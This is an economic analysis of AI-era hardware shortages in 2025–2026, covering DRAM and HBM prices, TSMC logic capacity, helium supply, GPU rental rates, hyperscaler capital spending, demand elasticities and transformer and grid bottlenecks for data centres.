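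Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. In February 2026 TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast of the first-quarter increase from 55–60 per cent to 90–95 per cent. Price rises then slowed, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast an increase of 13 to 18 per cent for the third quarter. The revenue figures below also come from TrendForce, as reported in TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* for the first row and Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) for the middle of 2026. The last two rows draw on a bulletin from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, *北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

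| Quarter | Rise in ordinary DRAM contract price | DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | $41.4 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | – |

DRAM makers probably shipped slightly more memory in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Revenue rose 4.7-fold over that year, while the price rises in the table compound to between 4.9-fold and 5.6-fold, which would imply that shipments fell. But the table's prices exclude HBM, which brought in roughly 23 per cent of DRAM revenue in 2025. If HBM prices stayed flat, the average price of all DRAM rose about 4.3-fold and the volume shipped rose by about 9 per cent, or between 2 and 16 per cent across the range of price rises.

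Micron's accounts show that its DRAM prices rose by around 65 per cent in the three months to February 2026, while the amount of memory it shipped grew by around 5 per cent.

Slower price rises in late 2026 don't mean that the shortage is ending. Long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, according to Yicai, and makers of phones and PCs are reaching the limit of what they can pay. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading makers to cut supply by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts can be right only if the cuts fall on particular customers or older products while shipments of server memory grow.

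### Why memory makers could not build faster

Memory makers ran out of cleanroom space, the nearly dust-free halls that chipmaking tools have to stand in. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so plants that could have eased the shortage in 2026 would have needed approval in 2023 or 2024, when the makers were cutting investment.

Micron expects its Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a plant in Singapore to begin contributing to HBM packaging during 2027, and a site at Tongluo in Taiwan to ship meaningful volumes in its 2028 fiscal year, according to Upcurious. Micron also blames the shortage on the wafers that HBM uses up and the shrinking gains from each new generation of DRAM technology. Samsung and SK Hynix have new factories coming online too, but TrendForce still expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 (*DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2026). It forecasts that ordinary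 DRAM prices will rise by 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of that year and by no more than 5 per cent in each of the last two. It expects prices to level off near their peak and not return to 2025 levels.

Epoch AI reports that large buyers tried to speed this up by offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for the lithography machines to equip them. Although memory makers were not short of cash by then, with Micron's gross margin at about 75 per cent, such an offer would leave the buyers to bear the loss if demand collapsed after the factory opened, as it did in 2023. That could persuade a cautious maker to build more for 2028, but it would add almost nothing to supply in 2026.

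### Three-nanometre logic and the limits of outbidding

Logic was the easiest part for AI designers to get in 2024 and 2025, but it became much harder to get in 2026. AI chips moved from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre production while most high-end phone and PC processors were still made on 3-nanometre lines. Buyers cannot quickly move orders from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, because both lag behind TSMC at this level and designers fix most chip designs one to three years ahead. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that by September 2026 TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity at the same time.

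TSMC raised its target for 3-nanometre output to 165,000 wafers a month and its wafer prices by just over 5 per cent, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Prices of ordinary memory rose about fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's prices rose less because it tends to ration capacity instead of charging as much as customers would pay. Nvidia booked logic, packaging, high-bandwidth memory and circuit-board materials early. TrendForce reports that Google was slower to secure some components and that the resulting shortages limited its growth. Amazon's chip unit later won a larger allocation of 3-nanometre wafers.

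Chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates, according to a summary by upcurious, that a gigawatt of Rubin-generation computing needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. At that rate, TSMC's target would be enough for 3 gigawatts a month if phone and PC makers took none of the wafers. Patel expects the lasting limit to be the supply of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and estimates that each gigawatt requires about 3.5 of them. ASML will probably build 60 to 70 in 2026 and only a little over 100 a year by 2030, because its thousands of specialised suppliers cannot expand quickly.

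### The helium cut-off of 2026

Most of these shortages began with a surge in demand, but the Iran war disrupted the supply of helium, an unreactive gas used in chip factories. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. The war disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for Qatar's exports. The strait also carries natural gas that Taiwan and South Korea burn to generate electricity. In July China temporarily banned its own helium exports. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the loss at about 30 per cent of world supply and noted that other unreactive gases would be far more expensive.

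There is no good public estimate of how much chip output, if any, was lost to the helium disruption. Indirect evidence suggests the loss was small. DRAM shipments grew modestly in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce attributed the limited supply to makers reserving new capacity for servers. The quarterly rise in memory prices slowed from around 60 per cent to around 15 per cent as the disruption continued, when it should have accelerated if a lack of helium had been cutting output. In August, TSMC's Jun He named memory and the substrates on which finished chips sit as the bottlenecks, and did not mention gas. However, estimates of memory volumes can be wrong by several percentage points, so they would not reveal a loss of 2 or 3 per cent.

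Chip factories seem to have avoided a stoppage mainly by changing suppliers. By mid-July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The switch left chipmakers dependent on one country again, and in October the American government classed helium as a critical material (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Helium is a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers could pay far more for it than most other users. They mostly faced a high price and a change of supplier, with no clear equivalent of the missing part that stopped carmakers in 2021.

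### Elasticity over one year and over three

Memory supply barely responded within a year. The average price rose 4.3-fold while output rose 9 per cent, which gives a supply elasticity of about 0.07, with changes measured against the average of the two points as before. The highest estimate of output gives 0.12. Both figures may overstate the response to price, because better production technology raises the amount of memory on each wafer every year regardless of price.

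Dividing the growth in supply by the rise in price can overstate how strongly supply responds to price, as packaging shows. If TSMC's packaging price rose by 20 per cent, the increase it was reportedly considering, while capacity grew ninefold in three years, the elasticity would be about 9. But TSMC was responding mainly to orders and forecasts, and would have built much of that capacity at the old price. Counting only the 30 to 50 per cent by which capacity exceeded earlier forecasts lowers the elasticity to between 1.4 and 2.1. Even that assumes that the higher price, rather than the unexpected orders, led TSMC to build more.

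The three-year supply response for memory depends on factories that have yet to open. If they lift output in late 2028 to 50 per cent above what it would otherwise have been, the supply elasticity would be 0.3 with prices still at five times their 2025 level, or 0.6 with prices back down to twice that level. Makers decide whether to build based on the price they expect over a plant's life, and nobody records that price.

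Another problem is that recorded prices did not balance supply and demand. Contract prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were falling in early 2026 even though buyers could not get enough, and TSMC rationed wafers while raising prices only slightly. The supply curve for ordinary memory also shifted, because each wafer that makers switched to HBM left less capacity for other memory.

Companies that faced higher demand for reasons unrelated to their costs would give a cleaner measurement of how supply responds to price. As the three largest memory makers shifted towards AI, customers for older types of memory turned to smaller suppliers. Taiwanese makers expanded, but not enough to replace the supply the large ones had withdrawn. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, doubled its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If its prices rose by about 60 per cent, in line with the market, it shipped about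 a quarter more memory than in the previous quarter, a supply elasticity of roughly 0.5. Its prices may have risen faster than the market's, which would make the elasticity lower.

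## Who paid the higher prices, and who went without?

Memory makers shipped only slightly more in 2026 than in 2025, so higher prices mostly determined who got the memory. The largest cloud companies paid the higher prices and kept building. Phone buyers paid more and got fewer phones. Many customers who rent AI chips or use AI services faced waiting lists or usage caps, which they couldn't always avoid by paying more.

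### How much of the extra spending was price

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). All four plan to spend more this year than they or their analysts expected in January, partly to buy more equipment and partly because the same equipment costs more.

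| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Increase that the company attributes to dearer components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | no figure |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | most of a $10 billion rise in April |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | about $25 billion |

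In April, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that higher component prices made up about $25 billion of the $190 billion the company then planned to spend (Microsoft, 2026). The same purchases would otherwise have cost $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's spending goes on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If the whole increase fell on that equipment, Microsoft was paying about a quarter more for it.

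Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed all of the company's $20 billion increase to memory costs. Meta (2026) said that its April increase reflected higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", extra data centre costs. Alphabet's largest increase, in July, seems to have come mostly from higher volume rather than higher prices. w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026) links it to faster delivery of capacity.

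The three price effects add up to between $50 billion and $55 billion, about 7 per cent of what the four companies now plan to spend. Their combined plans have risen by about $100 billion since January, after adding back $15 billion that Microsoft removed through an accounting change, so higher prices explain about half of the increase. In July, Microsoft (2026) began to assume that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15, which moved many leases out of the capital spending total without changing what the company meant to install. Its further cut in October, from $175 billion to $170 billion, was a real reduction in planned spending. Microsoft had the money, but capacity it expected from other companies arrived late.

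TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) suggests a much larger price effect than the 13 per cent of spending at Microsoft. TrendForce expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to rise by 98 per cent in 2026, with DRAM and flash memory taking 47 per cent of the total. If memory cost these companies three times as much as in 2025, the price increase would account for two-thirds of that memory bill, or 31 per cent of all their capital spending. Memory prices kept rising after Hood spoke, and Microsoft may have measured the increase against prices that it already expected in January, so the true figure for 2026 probably lies between 13 and 31 per cent.

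TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is harder to believe. It has total spending rising by another 50 per cent and memory taking 68 per cent of it. If total spending in 2025 is 100, spending on everything except memory would be 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027. The cloud companies would be spending less on processors, buildings and everything else while they expand.

### Can the builders keep paying?

Until recently the four companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. Fitzgerald puts the figure for the following year at $62 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's twelve-month total fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why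 Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

In October, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, the company's largest one-day fall, and Amazon's fell about 7 per cent. Meta's also fell 7 per cent, although its revenue and profits beat forecasts (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). AI spending was not the only cause. Growth in Alphabet's search business had slowed from 17 to 12 per cent in a quarter, and Amazon's advertising sales disappointed. Shares in Microsoft, which expects its free cash flow to stay positive until at least mid-2027, rose about 4 per cent.

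The falls did not make the companies cut their plans. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, while Meta has put off giving a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in total that year, about $270 billion more than in 2026. If their cash from operations did not grow, they would need more than $200 billion from savings or investors.

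The largest builders could pay the higher prices for a year or two. Alphabet ended June with $242.5 billion in cash and securities and had recently borrowed $100 billion, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)* (2026). Meta has over $82 billion and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell. Amazon nearly doubled its long-term debt in the first half of 2026, to $128.9 billion, but its cash from operations also grew by a third over the year, according to Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)* (2026). On these numbers, finance did not limit the largest builders in 2026, but it could from 2028 if spending keeps growing faster than revenue.

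If money ran short, chip orders would probably fall first. Hood told analysts in July that processors are the largest part of Microsoft's spending and have short lead times, so the company can slow its purchases if demand weakens. Other buyers may have less freedom to cut back. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations.

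Smaller cloud companies have less financial room than any of these four. Many of them borrow to buy chips and pledge the chips as security, so their lenders care about how much the chips will rent for. Rising rents made these loans safer in 2026. If rents fell, new loans would be harder to get just as the borrowers' income dropped.

### What it costs to rent an AI chip

In 2023, when H100s were scarce, some cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour to rent one. By 2025 customers could rent one for $2 to $3 an hour. Nvidia had shipped millions more by then and had released a newer generation, Blackwell. Rents began rising again at the end of 2025, and the H100's was up about 30 per cent by April 2026.

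Newer chips seem to have risen far more. Press reports put the increase from January to late October 2026 at about 160 per cent for the H200 and 120 per cent for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Published rents come from several indices that measure different things, which makes long comparisons unreliable. Two sets of figures each cover several chips at one date:

| Rent per chip per hour | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
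|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| Implied prices, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

The September row comes from Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index. Chips can be compared within a row, but the two dates can't be reliably compared within a column, because a gap between them could come from a difference in method as easily as from the market.

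Two measures of a chip's rental price can differ widely on the same day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed H100 rentals from smaller cloud companies, which stood at $2.74 in mid-October, with the median advertised rate of $3.53, which was 29 per cent higher. A price series that switched from completed rentals to advertised rates would show a large rise that never happened.

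The shortage of memory is clearest in rents for the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory and can read it faster. Ornn's September rent for the H200 was 39 per cent above the H100's, and in the November figures it was more than double the H100's. Renters who serve AI agents have a good reason to pay more for the H200 because agents depend heavily on memory speed.

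Scarcity of new chips also raised the rent on old ones. Ornn's H100 rent rose by 22 per cent in the month to 7 September, which 정 attributes to companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour and does about as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, which works out to $2.70 for each H100's worth of computing. Customers who had to settle for H100s paid about 20 per cent more than that. The market is also volatile, and the H100's hourly rent moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 over those 30 days.

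### How the largest AI companies got more

The companies with the fastest-growing revenue could afford these prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and that Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and its quarterly spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the following quarter.

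One deal gives an idea of what such a buyer will pay. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the payment covered only those, running all year, the rent would be

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) = $5.71 an hour for each H100-equivalent,

about twice the rent of an H100 that autumn. The true rate is lower because of the share in Colossus 2, but it would fall to $3 only if that share added about 270,000 more H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also thinks that Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

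When some buyers' compute grows faster than the world's total, everyone else's must grow more slowly than the total. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the end of 2025, and quadruple it every year while the total grows 2.5-fold a year. Everyone else's compute still grows 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.8-fold in the second, but shrinks by 7 per cent in the third.

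The example probably exaggerates how soon this would happen, since the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025 and OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply that its growth will slow. But it shows why a shortage that barely affects the largest AI companies can be severe for their competitors. In 2025 and 2026 those competitors could still add chips quickly, because the two companies had started with a small share of that stock.

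### Rationing without higher prices

Cloud companies were turning customers away even while rents on older chips were low. Tunguz, an investor, has collected executives' remarks about the shortage. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs". A month later Safra Catz, who then ran Oracle, said Oracle was still "waving off customers" or scheduling them for later. At the time, an H100 rented for well under half its 2023 peak. Rents on single chips were a poor measure of this shortage because a company that wants tens of thousands of the newest chips in one building cannot replace them with spare H100s scattered among dozens of providers.

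The rationing reached ordinary users in the spring of 2026. According to The Economist, Anthropic limited access at busy times and changed its subscription plans, apparently to reduce usage, and its service was down for an average of about 30 minutes a day in April. On 20 April GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting site, stopped taking new subscriptions for Copilot, its programming assistant. About a week later Microsoft turned to rationing by price, announcing that Copilot customers would pay by usage from 1 June. By July, Microsoft reported 50 million GitHub Copilot users and quarterly revenue growth of over 60 per cent for the product.

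Some rationing happens inside the cloud companies. Microsoft divides new capacity between its cloud customers, its own products, its research and the replacement of worn-out servers. Hood said in April that she expected the competition between Microsoft's own products and its cloud customers to continue. An outside customer competes with Microsoft's Copilot products for the same chips, and may not get them even by offering a higher price.

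Microsoft also got more from the equipment it had. Over the fiscal year, it cut the time between receiving a new AI chip and putting it to work by nearly 50 per cent in its largest regions. By July, its Copilot software was handling four times as much work on the same hardware as it had in January. Hood said customers bought the freed capacity within the same quarter. Their purchases are good evidence of unmet demand at current prices, and better evidence than unfilled orders, because these customers paid.

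The other large cloud companies are in the same position. Alphabet has turned to outside suppliers of computing capacity, which has somewhat reduced its profit margins, according to Jander's *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells* (2026). Amazon expects demand to exceed its capacity through 2027 (CRN, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). In April it had almost sold out of Trainium2, its own AI chip, and customers had reserved much of Trainium4, due in 2027.

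Advance contracts favour buyers that can commit money years ahead. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's commitments at $811 billion and Apple's at $57 billion. Memory makers have also moved to longer contracts with fewer customers, according to Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*. A startup willing to pay today's price for memory or chips may find that a larger company booked them last year, though it can still rent from that company if there is spare capacity.

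### Phones, PCs and fixed budgets

Buyers of consumer electronics had no such contracts. Burke and colleagues tracked shop listings and found that the average price of a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current type of PC memory, rose by 363 per cent in the year to September 2026. The price of two-terabyte solid-state drives of the fastest common type rose by 137 per cent. They also quote an IDC forecast that smartphone shipments will fall by 16.7 per cent in 2026 and the average price of a phone will rise by 27.6 per cent, to $581. On that forecast, the world will spend about 6 per cent more on phones and get a sixth fewer.

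The drop in PC sales came later than Microsoft expected, because PC makers built up stocks before prices rose further. In April the company forecast that its revenue from Windows on new PCs would fall by almost a fifth in the next quarter, and attributed about a third of that fall to memory prices. The revenue actually fell by 5 per cent. Microsoft now expects its revenue from Windows on new PCs and from its own devices to fall by nearly a fifth over the year to June 2027.

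Businesses that run their own servers face the same prices but lack a hyperscaler's buying power. Hood argued that the increases hurt them more than cloud customers, and Amazon has said that higher hardware prices are leading more customers to consider its cloud. If so, some businesses that were outbid for memory by cloud companies will end up renting it from them.

What academics and startups lost is harder to count, since nobody records the experiments they did not run. With $100,000 from a fixed grant, a research group could have rented an H100 for about 37,000 hours at Ornn's rate in early August 2026 and for about 30,000 hours a month later, 18 per cent fewer. A startup that has to make one round of funding last is in much the same position, unless it can show investors that demand for its product is growing as fast as its costs.

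### How strongly buyers respond to price

These cases imply very different demand elasticities. Spending is price times quantity, so if the elasticity is *d*, a 1 per cent price rise changes spending by about (1 − *d*) per cent. Amazon raised its planned spending by the full extra cost of memory, so it planned to buy the same amount as before. Its elasticity in 2026 was therefore close to zero. A research group on a fixed grant spends the same whatever the price, so its elasticity is exactly 1.

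IDC's phone forecast implies a price elasticity of about 0.75. The average price rose 27.6 per cent partly because makers sold fewer cheap models, so the price of any given phone rose less and the true elasticity may be higher. It is lower if phone sales would have fallen even without the price rise.

Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud to estimate short-run price elasticities of demand for AI services, and found them to be just above 1. They call the estimates preliminary. Where customers can easily switch between models, as on OpenRouter, some of the use a model loses when its price rises moves to other models. Total use of AI would then fall by less than use of that model, and the elasticity for AI as a whole would be below 1.

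GitHub Copilot's revenue jumped when it moved to metered billing and heavy users began to pay for what they used. This also suggests that demand is not very sensitive to price, but the evidence is weak because the number of users was growing at the same time.

For a large AI company, an elasticity of 0 to 0.5 seems reasonable over a year. Customers with fixed budgets have an elasticity of 1, and those who can easily do without AI or use a smaller model may have a higher one. Over several years every buyer has more ways to adjust, so all these figures should rise.

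### From a price rise to missing use

With an elasticity, one can estimate how much AI use a price rise prevents. Let *Q* be the amount of computing that customers use, *P* its price and *A* everything else that affects demand, and suppose that

ln *Q* = *A* − *d* × ln *P*.

If the price rises from *P*₀ to *P*₁, ln *Q* falls by *d* × ln(*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀). At the old price customers would have used *R* = (*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀)^*d* times as much. The rule that converts a shortfall in compute into a delay then gives

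delay in years = *d* × ln(*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀) ÷ ln *g*,

where *g* is the yearly growth of compute. If the price doubles and *d* is 1, use is half of what it would have been. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the delay is 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. The table gives the missing share of use and the delay for other cases, starting with the 15 per cent that Microsoft was paying for dearer components and the 30 per cent rise in H100 rents.

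| Price rise | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7%, 1 month | 13%, 2 months | 19%, 3 months |
| 30% | 12%, 2 months | 23%, 3 months | 33%, 5 months |
| 100% | 29%, 5 months | 50%, 9 months | 65%, 14 months |

These figures compare actual use with use at the old price, but that baseline is too high because computing normally gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that what AI chips deliver per dollar improves by around 30 per cent a year, so the rent on an H100 should have fallen by about 10 per cent between November 2025 and April 2026. It rose by 30 per cent instead, which left it about 45 per cent above the expected level. With an elasticity of 1, this raises the missing share of use from 23 to 31 per cent and the delay from three months to five.

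Software improvements, by contrast, lower what users pay, because customers buy answers rather than chip time. The fourfold gain in Copilot's efficiency in about six months would outweigh any of the price rises in the table. Meta expects to cut the cost of running Muse, its AI system, more than tenfold within a year. AI use can therefore grow very fast even as chips get more expensive. The calculation shows only how much faster it would have grown with cheaper chips.

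The formula overstates the loss when applied to spot prices, the rents that customers pay without a long contract. With an elasticity of 1, a 120 per cent rise in B200 rents would imply that 55 per cent of use was missing, a delay of ten months. But few large users pay the spot price for most of their computing, because they own their chips or rent them under multi-year contracts. In July 2026 Microsoft's customers had signed up for $678 billion of future services, with an average term of 2.3 years.

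Suppose customers want 100 units of computing at the old price and suppliers have only 95. Customers with contracts hold 90 units and use them all. The other customers want 10 units but can get only 5, so with an elasticity of 1 the spot price doubles. The same shortage would raise the price less if the spot market were larger. Applying the formula to the whole market would give a loss of 50 units and a delay of nine months, but the true loss is 5 units and the true delay is about three weeks.

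This correction can go too far. A contract holder that can rent out its chips gives up the spot rent when it uses them itself, so the spot price still affects how much computing it uses. xAI, for example, built Colossus 1 for its own models and then rented all of it to Anthropic. Most cloud customers probably can't easily resell what they have booked, so the true loss should be closer to the smaller figure, though nobody publishes the share of computing sold at spot prices.

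The price of a single chip also overstates the loss, since customers can switch to another. In the last week of November, B200 rents rose by 4.7 per cent while B300 rents fell by 5.7 per cent, so a customer willing to use either chip saw little change.

Usage caps cause an error in the other direction. If a provider still charges $20 a month but cuts the allowance by a third, a subscriber who was using the full allowance loses a third of their use. The formula gives a loss of zero because the official price hasn't changed. Even if the cut is treated as a 50 per cent rise in the price per unit, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a loss of only 18 per cent. A price series also leaves out the people whom GitHub turned away in April 2026.

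## Did shortages of power and grid equipment delay data centres?

Shortages of power and electrical equipment delayed many data centres in 2025 and 2026, but builders still completed a record amount of capacity. Nearly 6 gigawatts opened worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). One gigawatt can supply about a million American homes. Delays affected newer developers most. Two industry data firms disagree about how much of the capacity planned for 2026 would be late, partly because they count different projects.

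### Why a small part can stop a large site

Grids carry electricity over long distances at high voltage to reduce losses. A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage at the power plant. A large power transformer lowers it near the customer, and smaller distribution transformers lower it further. Switchgear connects these stages and cuts off a faulty one before it damages the others. A data centre without transformers or switchgear cannot safely take power, even if it has its chips.

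OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, is expected to draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). If its large transformers cost $100 million, doubling their price would add about a quarter of a per cent to the cost of the campus. If they arrived a year late, the other $40 billion of equipment and buildings would sit idle until then, unless the owner found another way to power them.

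A single part can also delay a transformer. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one insulated fitting in the mechanism that adjusts the voltage. A large transformer cannot ship without this fitting.

Getting a grid connection can take longer than getting any piece of equipment. Engineers simulate the network at peak demand with the new site attached. If the site would overload a line or substation, the utility has to upgrade that line or substation before supplying full power. Developers usually have only one grid to connect to at a given location, whereas they can buy transformers from several makers.

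### Transformer prices rose most where waits were shortest

The US price and demand figures below come from *Transformer troubles*, which Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske wrote for the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The lead times come from the firm's survey in the second quarter of 2025, as reported in Power Magazine.

| Type of transformer | Growth in demand since 2019 | Price rise since 2019 | Average lead time |
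|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up | 274% | 45% | 144 weeks |
| Power | 116% | 77% | 128 weeks |
| Distribution | 30–80% | 78–95% | shorter, and improving |

Demand for step-up transformers nearly quadrupled, yet their price rose least. If prices had balanced supply and demand, this could only have happened because step-up units were easier to make, and the 144-week wait suggests they were not. Makers of large transformers seem to have let orders pile up instead of charging what the most impatient buyers would have paid. Arrow's model of slowly adjusting prices predicts a lasting shortage in that case.

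Other estimates are similar. IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* estimates that power transformers cost about 75 per cent more in real terms than in 2019, and that the wait for large ones is up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) also reports a four-year wait, citing analysts at PwC. These are the longest waits, so they do not show that the average has risen above Wood Mackenzie's estimate of two and a half years.

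Part of the price rise was profit. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that makers' margins on power transformers had grown fourfold since 2020, to about 20 per cent of the unit's cost. If a transformer's price rose from 100 in 2019 to 177 now, the margin would have risen from between 5 and 9 to about 35. On those figures, wider margins explain between a third and two-fifths of the increase, and materials and labour explain the rest.

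The spike in transformer prices had mostly ended by 2026. The American government's index of these prices rose by only 4.1 per cent in the year to March, according to YCharts' *US Producer Price Index* (2026). It barely moved between January, when it stood at 449.3, and May, when it stood at 449.9, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). A broader index, which also covers switchgear and motors, rose 8 per cent between December 2025 and October 2026, with more than half of the increase coming after June, according to the bureau. Buyers were still waiting years for equipment, so transformer prices alone were a misleading guide to the shortage.

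There is less public data on switchgear. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) shows indices for circuit breakers and switchgear rising by 85 and 47 per cent respectively between 2019 and 2025, though these appear to measure demand, not price. SemiAnalysis puts lead times for most critical electrical equipment at over a year, and says that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have filled their main production lines for three to four years. Gas turbines are scarcer still, with a lead time of five years according to the IEA. Turbine makers negotiate prices order by order, so a full order book is better evidence of scarcity than any published price.

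Factories have been slow to expand. Thomas and colleagues count about $1.8 billion of announced investment in North American transformer capacity since 2023 and think it is too little. Manufacturers lack skilled workers and worry that demand will not last, and the United States has only one domestic supplier of the special steel used in transformer cores. Specialised factory equipment alone can take two to four years to obtain, according to BloombergNEF figures in Megaproject. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia that it expects to open in 2028.

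Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue. SemiAnalysis has heard of deposits of 10 to 15 per cent for on-site power systems. Hyperscalers can reserve transformers before choosing a building design, which small developers often can't do. Some American companies also buy from Chinese makers, though few admit it.

### Capacity auctions cost seven times as much but brought few new plants

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people between Chicago and New Jersey. Its capacity auctions pay power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. One auction cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, according to Works in Progress. The next three all cleared at a regulator-approved price cap, between $325 and $333 per megawatt per day, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for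 Third Time*. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at about $555, and at $777 around Chicago (New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*).

These prices matter to households but hardly to an AI company. A data centre that uses 100 megawatts would pay roughly

100 × $325 × 365 = $11.9 million a year

at the cap, or about $20 million at the uncapped price. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, such a site takes over $3 billion to build.

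The higher price brought little new supply. PJM (2026) announced that the July 2026 auction secured 138,318 megawatts, of which 525, or 0.4 per cent, came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. The total fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard. The whole region had fallen short in only one earlier auction, the one immediately before. PJM can still serve its customers, with a reserve margin of 14.7 per cent, but it runs a greater risk of having to cut power to some of them. It plans to let new data centres connect sooner if they agree to reduce their power use when supply is tight.

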